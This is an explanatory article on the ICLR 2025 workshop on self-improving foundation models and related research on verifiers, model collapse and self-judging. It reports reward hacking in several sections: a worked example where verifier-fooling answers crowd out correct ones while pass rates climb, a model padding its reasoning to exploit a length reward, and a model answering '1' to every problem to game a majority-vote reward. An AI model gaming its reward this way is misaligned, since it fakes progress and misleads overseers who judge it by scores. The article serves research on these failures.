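# The ICLR 2025 Workshop on Scaling Self-Improving Foundation Models without Human Supervision

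## The workshop of 27 April 2025: purpose, organisers and programme

The workshop on Scaling Self-Improving Foundation Models without Human Supervision (SSI-FM) was a one-day event in Singapore on Sunday 27 April 2025. It was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main annual machine learning conferences. Foundation models are large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The organisers wanted to know how these models could keep improving once people stop supplying the examples they learn from. Self-improvement here means training a model, or changing the system built around it, with data and judgements that models produce.

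Even when people no longer write the training examples, they may still choose the practice problems, write the answer key or the tests, or decide how quickly the material gets harder. The main question about the workshop's papers and the research that followed is how much of this human work each method kept, and what went wrong without it.

### Why models would have to make their own data

The organisers explained their reasons for the workshop on its website, *Scaling Self-Improving Foundation Models*. Developers build language models chiefly by pre-training them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet. The organisers argued that this text is finite, or at least grows more slowly than the demand for it, and they expected developers to run out of good enough text soon. In robotics, recordings of real robots at work were already scarce.

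The organisers also wrote that further pre-training on internet data was already likely to bring smaller gains than certain test-time techniques, which use extra computation when a model answers a question (for instance, by sampling many answers and choosing among them). These techniques let a model produce better answers than its usual ones, and those answers could in principle serve as training material. The organisers concluded that models would have to learn from synthetic data, which is training data produced by the same model or a different one instead of a person.

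The organisers gave no date or figure for the shortage. They called methods of self-improvement "essential" if good text runs out. If supply merely lags behind demand, such methods are useful, but developers could also pay for more human writing or use the existing text more efficiently. Eleven months after the workshop, Yang (2026), in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually self-improving AI*, still counted dependence on finite, human-generated data among three ways in which human creators limit what AI systems can do. Another was the difficulty of teaching a pre-trained model new facts from a small specialised collection of documents.

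### How it differs from supervised and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, people supply the right answers and the model learns to reproduce them. Pre-training needs no such labels, but people still choose the data, usually by rules of thumb that have little to do with the learning algorithm. In self-improvement, choosing the data is part of the algorithm. The model generates candidate examples, something judges them, and the model trains on the ones that pass. The updated model then generates the next batch, so a bad choice in one round affects the examples in the next.

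Reinforcement learning seems closer to self-improvement, since it also trains a model on its own attempts and strengthens those that earn a high reward. The organisers saw two differences. First, reinforcement learning ordinarily deals with an unpredictable environment, whereas in many uses of self-improvement the only randomness comes from the model's own outputs. They hoped that algorithms designed for this narrower setting would outperform generic ones. The second and more important difference is that reinforcement learning algorithms typically assume an accurate source of reward, such as the score in a game. Self-improvement, as the organisers defined it, has no such source and relies on learned verifiers that "can fail arbitrarily".

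A verifier is whatever judges an output: a program, a test suite, a trained reward model or the model itself. Using a model as the verifier is appealing because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025) calls this advantage the generation-verification gap, meaning how much a model gains when it filters or reweights its outputs by its own judgement of them. The organisers, who called it the "verification-generation gap", warned that an algorithm cannot naively exploit it, because training will also exploit the verifier's mistakes.

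Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, 20% wrong in a way that always fools the verifier, and 20% wrong in ordinary ways. The verifier passes 90% of the right answers, all of the deceptive ones and 20% of the ordinary mistakes. If the model is repeatedly trained on the answers that pass, and reproduces their mixture exactly each time, its accuracy rises to 70% after two rounds because the ordinary mistakes have almost gone. But the verifier passes deceptive answers slightly more often than right ones, so from then on they gradually replace the right ones. Accuracy falls to 51% after ten rounds and 27% after twenty. Meanwhile, the share of answers that pass climbs from 78% to 97%, so anyone tracking only that share would think the model was steadily improving.

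Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score used in training or selection without doing the intended task better. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in a model trained repeatedly on model-made data, and it can happen without a verifier. The organisers held that badly designed self-improvement leads to collapse with more training, and that traditional reinforcement learning avoids this because its reward is meaningful. This contrast is somewhat too simple, because a test suite gives exact results only on the cases its author thought to include, and a program can pass them all without doing the job. The danger depends on how far the verifier's judgements differ from what people wanted, and they can differ even when the verifier is hand-written.

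Other researchers distinguished between kinds of verifier in much the same way. The abstract of *Understanding Inference Time Compute*, a talk at the AI and statistics conference AISTATS, credits recent breakthroughs in AI reasoning to methods with a ground-truth verifier of correctness. It treats self-improvement as what becomes possible when a language model or another learned model does the judging. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a paper from the month after the workshop, counts even automatic checking as dependence on people, since people design the checkers. Its method trains a model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers, and infers correctness from how well the model's own answers agree. The simplest way to do this is majority voting, which samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct.

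"Without human supervision" can mean that nobody labels the examples, or that nobody provides a way to check them either. The workshop's title does not specify which, and the organisers did not require the stricter meaning. Their topics included the limits of self-improvement (such as when a model still needs expert data) and the use of weak supervision to improve strong models.

### Selection, organisers and call for papers

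ICLR's workshop chairs, Sui, Alquier and colleagues, reported in *Workshops at ICLR 2025* that they had accepted 40 of 122 proposals. The conference had accepted 20 of 103 a year earlier, and it took more in 2025 because it had more rooms and a second day of workshops. Each proposal received at least three reviews. In *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025*, Dieng, Oala and colleagues had asked reviewers to consider, among other things, whether a topic was important and timely and whether it would lead to new ideas or repeat old debates.

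Six researchers organised SSI-FM: Amrith Setlur, Katie Kang, Aviral Kumar, Feryal Behbahani, Roberta Raileanu and Rishabh Agarwal. Kumar was at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the participant list for IVADO's event *The Future of Language Models and Transformers*. ICLR barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshops, though they could introduce the day or moderate a panel. It also expected them to stay out of decisions on submissions from their own institutions.

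The workshop's call for papers allowed submissions of up to nine pages, or up to four for a "tiny paper", not counting references and supplementary material. ICLR had closed its separate track for tiny papers and now required every workshop to consider them. The format was meant for newcomers and people with few resources, and its authors were eligible for travel funding. They had to apply by 2 March, three days before the workshop was due to tell them whether their papers had been accepted.

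Submissions closed on 11 February 2025 and decisions were due on 5 March, which left 22 days for review. At least two reviewers and an area chair assessed each paper in a double-blind process. The workshop was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication. Authors could submit work that was under review elsewhere or had recently appeared, though the organisers preferred original work for the talks. These terms are normal for a workshop and suit early results, but acceptance is a weaker endorsement than acceptance by the main conference.

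### The programme

The workshop met in rooms Garnet 214–215 of the conference venue. ICLR's local programme lists it from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Singapore time on Sunday 27 April. ICLR's event page, *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, lists the start as 6 p.m. on Saturday 26 April because it uses Pacific time.

Two related workshops on the same day each covered half of the problem. One was about whether synthetic data would solve the problem of data access, including access to data restricted by privacy or copyright. The other, VerifAI, was about combining generative models with formal tools such as theorem provers, which can establish that a result is correct. SSI-FM was about joining data generation and verification in a loop, where a model produces the data and the judge is often a fallible model.

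Four papers made up the first group of contributed talks, ICLR's *Contributed talks 4x* (2025):

- "Can Language Models Falsify? The Need for Inverse Benchmarking", on whether models can show that a wrong solution is wrong.
- "Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges", on models that progress to harder and longer problems than the ones they started with. (The transformer is the standard design of a language model.)
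- "Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs", on the lengthy written working that some large language models, or LLMs, produce before they answer.
- "A Self-Improving Coding Agent", on a programming agent that edits its own code.

The second group, ICLR's *Contributed Talks (2x)* (2025), had two:

- "AgentBreeder: Mitigating the AI Safety Impact of Multi-Agent Scaffolds via Self-Improvement". A scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps.
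- "An Architecture Search Framework for Inference-Time Techniques", on automatic search for good combinations of test-time techniques.

Half of these talks, the one on the coding agent and the two in the second group, are about the system around a model. The organisers' call invited work on software agents and multi-agent systems, although their opening argument was about a shortage of training text, which is no particular reason to rewrite an agent's code. Research on these systems shares a difficulty with research on training data, because an agent that revises its own scaffold also needs a way to judge whether the new version is better than the old.

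Shunyu Yao of the AI company OpenAI gave one of the invited talks, according to ICLR's *Invited Talk* (2025). ICLR also lists Minjoon Seo of the South Korean university KAIST and Ulyana Piterbarg of New York University as invited speakers. Its programme has no title or abstract for any of the three talks. The organisers also announced speakers or panellists from the Montreal institute Mila, Stanford, the University of Washington and Microsoft Research. ICLR returned to the subject in 2026 with a workshop on recursive self-improvement.

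### What the organisers said about safety

The organisers devoted a good part of their website to safety and alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. They invited work that uses self-improvement for safety, through methods such as debate between models or weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns well from a weaker supervisor's labels. Weak-to-strong generalization interests safety researchers because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The organisers also invited work on how self-improvement affects safety: how a model's behaviour changes during such training, whether theory can guarantee that the training is reliable, and how to keep a model's values from drifting away from human ones.

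In their ethics statement, the organisers justified holding the discussions by arguing that a better understanding of how these methods work, where they fail and where misalignment is likely would open up more ways of tackling long-term catastrophic risks. They expected most of the discussions to concern the principles behind the methods and thought they posed no immediate risk. They described safety as "a core capability" that researchers on self-improvement must study, and promised a place where capabilities and safety researchers could talk openly.

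The same understanding also speeds up capabilities. For example, a researcher who finds out why a self-training loop collapses learns both where a human check would help most and how to keep the loop running longer without one. The organisers wanted the second result, since training on synthetic data without collapse was among their goals. Their argument works if people use such findings to build safeguards at least as fast as others use them to build stronger systems, but they give no reason in the ethics statement to expect that. A better defence, which the organisers did not make, might be that developers short of data will pursue self-improvement anyway, so safety researchers gain more from open study than they lose.

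The stated priority was also not reflected in every part of the event. The website's list of topics includes self-improvement for alignment and safety, but the list in the call for papers omits it, although the call did welcome other topics. Only one of the six contributed talks, AgentBreeder, has safety in its title. Titles are a crude measure, since another talk, on whether models can refute wrong answers, bears on how far to trust them as judges. Among the posters, *I-SHEEP*, by Liang, Qu and colleagues, presented a method of "self-alignment", but the word there mainly refers to teaching a raw pre-trained model to follow instructions, which makes the model more useful but not necessarily safer.

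## Training on a model's own outputs: gains and degradation

By the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, a model cannot gain information by processing its own outputs, so it is puzzling that training on them ever helps. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), presented at the main ICLR conference, proposes that such training makes the model's existing knowledge easier to extract. A language model can easily calculate how probable it finds a given answer, but searching all possible answers for the most probable one can be intractable. A model may therefore rate a good answer highly and still seldom produce it.

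### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it rates highest. In the simplest version, the model answers each question N times, and the researchers keep the answer with the highest probability under the model. They then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the kept answers. Afterwards, it should produce on the first attempt what used to take N attempts.

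This works only if the top-rated answer turns up among the samples. If the model produces it once in 20 attempts, 50 samples will include it 92% of the time. If the model produces it once in 10,000 attempts, the figure is 0.5%. Huang and colleagues express the condition as a coverage coefficient:

C = the average, over all questions x, of 1/p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model gives its own top-rated answer to question x. They proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples any such method needs grows roughly in proportion to C. A few questions can dominate the average. For example, if p is 1/2 for 99 questions and 1/10,000 for one more, C is about 102, although it would be 2 without the last question. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, but the proof assumes more about the model's structure and a clear gap between the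 best and second-best answers.

The theory guarantees only that the model will give its top-rated answer, which may be wrong. Training with N = 50 improved the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-Mini by 19.2% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 12.5% on logic puzzles, and by only 1.8% on school arithmetic. These gains are relative to the accuracy of the original model when it chose the likeliest next word at each step. In separate tests without training, picking the top-rated sample sometimes lowered accuracy. Some models were too weak for their ratings to mean much, and sometimes the top-rated answers were short ones that skipped necessary working.

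People wrote the questions, but the training used no answer key. The researchers did need an answer key to choose which models and tasks to use, since they picked combinations that had already looked promising. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the figures probably overstate how well the method works.

### From short problems to long ones

Sharpening has little to offer on problems that a model almost never solves. Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, one of the workshop's contributed talks, got round this by making the problems harder a little at a time. Their procedure for addition runs as follows:

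1. Train a model on two million solved problems up to a fixed length.
2. Have it answer 50,000 new problems that are one digit longer.
3. Where necessary, discard answers that look unreliable.
4. Continue training on the original problems and all the self-labelled ones, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.
5. Return to step 2 with problems one digit longer again.

The loop relies on the model being able to solve problems slightly harder than those it has trained on. Most experiments used a transformer with 14 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most language models.

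| Task | Solved examples went up to | Filter | Model reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | none | 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 digits | none | over 120 digits |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | length | about 75 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | length and vote | 9 by 9 digits |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 steps | vote | 30 steps |

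The main result in the abstract is an improvement from 10-digit to 100-digit addition. In the detailed experiments, the model that reached 100 digits started from 16 digits and used reversed numbers, with the units digit first. This order makes addition much easier for a transformer because each digit of the answer then depends on only a small part of the input. Lee and colleagues also tried pre-trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters on this task, and these progressed faster than the small model.

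The harder tasks needed filters. Wrong answers to unfamiliar problems were often too short because the model had dropped digits or steps. A length filter therefore removed any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. Ordinary addition deteriorated within ten rounds without this filter, but with it accuracy stayed above 98% for up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

The other filter takes a majority vote among separately trained models instead of among repeated samples from one model. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. When multiplying 5-digit by 6-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

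Voting magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have. On a question with two possible answers, five independent votes that are each 90% accurate give a majority that is right 99.1% of the time. If each vote is 40% accurate, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time. Requiring four votes out of five widens the gap: 99.95% of the accepted answers are right in the first case and 20.5% in the second. Multiplication avoids this problem because it has a vast number of possible wrong answers, so models that err in different ways rarely agree. If models share a misconception, however, their wrong answer can win the vote. Such mistakes matter more when the vote serves as the training reward, as it did in later work.

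The loop fails mainly through what Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche", in which mistakes in the n-digit training data make the model worse at n+1 digits, and its answers there become the next training data. Going from 16 to 100 digits one digit at a time takes 84 rounds. If each round preserved 99% of the previous round's accuracy, 43% would remain after 84 rounds, compared with 92% if each round preserved 99.9%. In practice, accuracy does not fall this steadily. When the researchers deliberately added wrong answers, the model tolerated them up to a threshold and then its accuracy crashed. It tolerated more after 20 rounds than after five, and random answers did less harm than plausible errors such as a dropped digit. Further training made the model more likely to repeat old mistakes instead of correcting them.

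Nobody labelled the longer problems, but people supplied millions of solved examples, a program to generate new problems, a measure of difficulty and a schedule for increasing it. For multiplication, they also designed the written steps that the model had to follow. A faster schedule reduced the number of rounds, but for copying and reversed addition the researchers decided how much to raise the difficulty by checking accuracy on test problems, which requires an answer key. They acknowledged that nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for most real mathematics or language.

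### Repeated self-alignment without an answer key

Following instructions is one such task, since it has many acceptable answers and no obvious scale of difficulty. In I-SHEEP, the workshop poster by Liang and colleagues, a raw pre-trained model is given a few example tasks, generates about 10,000 new instructions and answers them. It then scores its own answers. The researchers drop those that score below a threshold and train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This new model produces the data for the next round.

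They tested Qwen-1.5 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, and TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | IFEval: first round | IFEval: best round | IFEval: last round | TriviaQA: before training | TriviaQA: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 15.5% | 16.3% (round 2) | 13.7% (round 3) | 31.2% | 12.5% |
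| 7 billion | 28.5% | 30.1% (round 2) | 29.2% (round 3) | 51.0% | 40.5% |
| 32 billion | 33.5% | 36.4% (round 3) | 33.8% (round 4) | 65.9% | 59.0% |
| 72 billion | 35.7% | 44.6% (round 5) | 42.3% (round 6) | 58.1% | 70.0% |

The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved the most and for the longest. The gain of about 12 points on TriviaQA reported in the abstract applies only to this model, and all five smaller ones lost factual knowledge. In round four, however, the largest model's score on the conversation test MT-Bench fell from 7.97 to 5.45. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which contained only single exchanges and so did not help with the second turn of a conversation.

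Scoring its own answers helped the 72-billion-parameter model, which reached about 41% on IFEval after three rounds, compared with 37.5% without self-scoring. With filtering by the probability the model assigned to each example, the score fell from 36.6% to 33.3% over three rounds. Huang and colleagues used a similar signal successfully on mathematics, so a model's confidence seems much more useful on some tasks than on others.

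People wrote the 175 tasks the method starts from, the scoring criteria, and the rules for removing malformed data, although the poster's abstract describes models that align themselves "from scratch with nothing". The researchers used benchmark results to set the threshold for self-scores and to decide when to stop. Only those results showed that the smallest model should stop after two rounds and the largest after five.

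### Model collapse and the role of real data

Repeated training can do much more damage than this. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes early model collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its outputs shrink to a narrow range. Chance alone can start the process. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of real text has a 37% chance of being missing from a 1,000-word sample. If it is missing, a simple model that learns by counting words in that sample would never produce it, and neither would any later model trained only on that model's output.

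Whether collapse follows depends heavily on what happens to the real data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, compared three policies in two statistical estimation problems and in the fine-tuning of language models:

- **Replace.** Each generation trains only on the previous one's output. Models collapsed in all three settings.
- **Accumulate.** Each generation trains on the real data and all the synthetic data so far. Test error stayed bounded, even though the share of real data shrank towards zero.
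- **Accumulate on a fixed budget.** Real and synthetic data pile up, but each generation trains on a sample of constant size. Performance declined slowly, without the explosive failure seen under replacement.

The original dataset is the human input in all three policies, which differ in how long they use it. The third is probably the most realistic for large developers, who cannot keep increasing the amount of training indefinitely.

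Avoiding collapse is still some way short of improving. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a simple language model that estimates how often each word follows a given context. Suppose every generation trains on n examples, of which a fraction α is fresh human data and the rest comes from the previous model. The expected squared error then settles at

R₀ / (1 − ((n − 1)/n)(1 − α)²)

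where R₀ is the error of the first model, trained on real data alone. With n = 1,000 and no fresh data, the error grows to 1,000 times R₀, at which point the model produces only one word in that context. With 10% fresh data it levels off at about 5.2 times R₀. It falls to zero if the fresh share stays above some minimum and n grows without limit. Bakshi and Chakraborty also showed that accumulating old data without adding fresh data cannot improve the model.

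That result does not contradict sharpening, because a model that only counts words has no hidden ability to draw out. It also helps explain why reports of collapse seem to conflict. *Context Collapse* recounts a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Such a model may still be stable, so it would count as a success if the standard is stability, but as a collapse if the standard is improvement with more data.

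In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-training improves larger language models. In each of three rounds, they had OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters write a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained the models on that text. When the models wrote without a prompt, the smaller one's average benchmark score fell from 59.9 to 58.6 and the larger one's from 65.3 to 63.6. Prompting them with snippets of real text did not prevent the decline, and filtering the output by the model's own probabilities did not raise their scores. Training on a billion tokens of real text improved the smaller model but did not raise the larger one's average score.

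Nakamura and colleagues concluded that reported cases of self-improvement probably succeeded because human-designed pipelines brought in outside intelligence. Their experiments support the part of this claim that free-running text is poor training material. But they did not remove the human-designed parts from a successful pipeline, which would have directly tested whether those parts explain the success.

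### When checking prevents collapse

A check on a model's outputs can bring in outside knowledge without new human examples. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) used a check that repairs faulty outputs instead of rejecting them. Their model turns a written description into an animated human figure, and its mistakes include feet that sink through the floor. A controller in a physics simulator imitates each generated movement as closely as physical laws allow, and the model trains on the imitation. The team published the work at a conference in 2024 and presented it as a poster at the workshop in 2025.

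The researchers ran this for 50 generations, starting from as few as 64 or as many as 2,794 recorded movements. With 64 recordings and uncorrected data, the quality and variety of the movements drifted away from those of real ones, and some movements did not match the description at all. The corrected version stayed stable. According to the abstract, it avoided collapse with synthetic data at "100%". The real recordings remained in the training set throughout, so this means one synthetic movement for every real one. After many generations, the corrected model was competitive with one trained only on the real recordings. The simulator therefore made synthetic data safe to use, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer synthetic data to more training on the real recordings.

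People contributed the recordings, the descriptions and the physics. The researchers removed movements involving chairs because the simulator's controller could not handle objects.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects outputs can also prevent collapse, but the model inherits its errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line or plane to data, that repeated filtering and retraining pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. For example, a model might start at −2 when the true value is 0 and the verifier's estimate is 1. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between model and verifier, the model reaches 0.02 after five rounds, which is almost exactly right. After 20 rounds it reaches 0.97 and has taken on nearly all of the verifier's error. A stricter verifier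 makes the model converge faster, but to the same value.

Yi and colleagues observed the early gains in two experiments. In the first, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier judged most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator still depended indirectly on human data. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed. In the second experiment, a small language model improved at summarising news over several rounds before levelling off. The filter chose summaries by comparing them with reference summaries from the dataset.

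Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) studied a verifier that knows the exact error of every synthetic answer and accepts those within a chosen tolerance. When training updates only some of a model's parameters, as in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, tightening the tolerance first reduces the final error and then increases it, because too few examples pass. Strict checking can also favour examples that the model already fits well, from which it can learn little. Adding some randomness to the answers can help by giving the verifier a wider range to choose from. When training updates every parameter and the tolerance is small compared with that randomness, the effect of the model's initial error shrinks by a constant factor each round, provided enough examples pass.

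## Models as judges of their own answers, 2025 to 2026

Few tasks have a physics simulator or a verifier trained on a lot of human data. The easiest substitute is the model itself, and whether it works depends on how well it can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

### The generation-verification gap

Song et al. measured this ability with the following quantity:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

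- f is the model that generates answers, and g is the model that judges them. In self-improvement they are the same model.
- J(f) is the average true quality of f's answers over all questions. In mathematics a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so J is simply accuracy.
- û is the score that g gives an answer without seeing the answer key.
- w turns the score into a weight. The simplest choice is 1 for scores that reach a threshold and 0 for the rest.
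- f[w(û)] is f after reweighting: the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times its weight.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. Its own check passes 30 of the right answers and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 45 answers that remain, 66.7% are right, up from 40%, so the gap is 26.7 points. A model that is already 99% accurate could gain one point at most, so Song et al. also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain. In the example, the relative gap is 26.7/60, or 44%.

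Song et al. sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. When the models explained their judgement before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap on mathematics problems rose steadily with pre-training compute. Song et al. conjectured that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and almost no method of checking helped small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

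The gap vanished on some tasks. The table gives results for Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Models gain almost nothing from checking their own answers to trivia questions, because checking takes the same knowledge as answering. Checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one, but even there only the largest models benefited. Small models may be unable to solve the puzzle or check a solution.

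On school arithmetic, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training for Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and it lasted no longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a large batch of samples was less likely to contain at least one right answer, perhaps because the models had failed to identify answers that were rare but correct. The models judged answers without an answer key, but Song et al. needed one to measure the gap and to find the best thresholds, which they used in their reported results.

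### Finding the flaw in a wrong program

A judge that only accepts or rejects can be right by luck. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), one of the workshop's contributed talks, describes a harder test in which a model has to prove that a program is wrong. Each of the 324 items in the benchmark, REFUTE, pairs a problem from the programming contest site Codeforces with a contestant's faulty submission. The model writes code that prints an input on which the submission should fail. A script checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, and the official solution shows whether the submission's output is wrong.

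The researchers prioritized programs that had passed all the contest's tests before another contestant broke them. They removed 58 programs that random inputs could break and 21 in which the contestant had planted a trap.

| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Counterexamples found from a plain prompt | Best result when it could run code | Result when shown the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
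| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

Reading the correct solution barely helped the models, so they were not failing simply because they could not solve the problem. Being able to run the solution helped some of them more. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 15.1% of the items when it wrote a random search that compared the faulty program's output with the correct program's.

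Sinha and colleagues concluded that verification can be harder for a model than solving the problem. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because they estimated the solving rates from the models' contest ratings and deliberately chose faulty programs whose bugs were harder to expose than average. Still, a self-judging model most needs to catch subtle errors, because those are the ones that remain in its training data. The scores are for models from early 2025 and do not show what later models can do.

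People supplied almost everything in this test: the problems, the mistakes, the official solutions and the rules for valid inputs. A model looking for errors in its own answer to an unsolved problem would have no official solution to compare it with.

### A reward for longer reasoning

The reward can go wrong even with an answer key. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, another of the contributed talks, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how reinforcement learning affects a model's written reasoning, in which it tries several approaches and corrects itself. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They then applied reinforcement learning on the 7,500 training problems of MATH and used a program to check each final answer against the key.

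At first a correct answer earned 1. Both models wrote longer and longer working until much of it overran the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. The researchers therefore made the reward depend on length as well:

- A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.
- Among correct answers, shorter ones earn more.
- Among wrong answers, longer ones lose less.
- An answer that hits the length limit gets a separate penalty.

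For example, a correct answer might earn 2 if it is very short and 1 if it nearly fills the space, while a wrong answer earns −2 if very short and −1 if nearly full length. Between those lengths, the reward follows a cosine curve, hence the name "cosine reward". It is meant to make the model brief when it can solve a problem and keep it thinking when it cannot. Training became more stable, and scores on other tests improved.

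The scheme also rewards padding. In the example, a model that has no idea how to solve a problem halves its loss by using all the available space. With enough training, the Llama model did this by repeating itself on hard questions. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They added a penalty for repeated phrases, applied to the repeated words themselves, and the working became shorter and test scores rose. The incentive to pad was greatest when accuracy was low, so harder material needed a stronger penalty. The answer key was sound throughout, but a rule that people had added to it created the loophole, and people had to notice the padding and write another rule.

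Yeo and colleagues also tested whether lower-quality answers would be good enough. They took 462,000 questions and solutions from the web, had one model extract a short final answer from each solution, and had QwQ-32B-Preview attempt each question twice. They kept the 115,000 questions for which at least one attempt matched the extracted answer. A model trained on this material scored higher than one trained only on MATH on TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems (28.1% against 25.2%), and on a sample of the broad test MMLU-Pro (41.4% against 34.6%), but lower on MATH's own test problems (48.6% against 59.4%). Without the filtering, the MMLU-Pro score was 35.1%, but it rose to 40.4% when a model was used to compare answers with the raw web solutions.

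Noisy labels can provide more breadth but somewhat less depth. They reduce the work of careful annotation, but most of the knowledge in them still comes from the people who wrote the web pages.

### Majority voting as the reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* presents Self-Rewarded Training, a method that bases rewards on majority voting instead of reference answers. Each solution that ends in the model's most common answer receives a reward, and the others receive none. Reinforcement learning then updates the model, and the updated model's answers determine the majority in the next round.

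They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-12K and the harder DAPO, and tested it on the American competitions AMC and AIME. Early in training, its accuracy rivalled that of a model trained with the true answers. The abstract, as revised in October 2025, adds that the model's feedback also improved for a while, which helped the next round of training.

With longer training on DAPO, the model's accuracy collapsed suddenly and completely, although its answers agreed with one another more than ever. The model had begun to write random strings of tokens that ended in the same answer to every problem, such as "1".

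Suppose, for example, that a model answers each problem ten times. On 70% of the problems, eight of the ten answers are right. On the other 30%, four answers give the same wrong result, two are right and the rest are scattered. Suppose also that the correct answer is 1 for one problem in 100.

| Behaviour | Average reward from voting | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.68 | 62% |
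| Always gives its original majority answer | 1.00 | 70% |
| Answers "1" to every problem | 1.00 | 1% |

The early improvement is the move from the first row to the second. But the second and third rows earn the same reward, and answering "1" is much simpler than solving the problems. With a true answer key, the third row would earn 0.01.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a milder form of this failure. Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most common answer to a question converges to 1, whether or not the answer is right. This explains the second row, where training makes the model's existing mistakes permanent. The third row is worse because the model also loses the answers it had right.

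The collapse did not occur when the researchers trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without giving it the answers. The model settled on one answer per problem, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggested that with so few problems, the model's answers to each one soon become consistent, and the reward then stops changing its behavior. With a large training set, the model keeps meeting new problems that it answers inconsistently, so giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy way to earn the reward.

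They tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of DAPO with its true answers and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. The peak came at nearly the same point on every test set, so a small answer key was enough.
- **Freezing the votes.** They took the majority answers from the original model once and never updated them. Training became stable and reached about the same accuracy. In the example, answering "1" everywhere would now earn almost nothing, but the original model's wrong votes would remain in the key.
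- **Choosing easier problems.** They trained on the easiest third of DAPO. Even after three passes through it, the model had not begun to game the reward, and its accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary reinforcement learning on all of DAPO with true answers. It made little difference whether they chose the problems with an answer key or by how strongly the model's votes agreed.

Frozen votes and vote-based selection need no answer key, but people still supplied the problems. The votes can be counted only because each problem has one short final answer. For an essay or a research plan, the method would need another way to decide which outputs agree.

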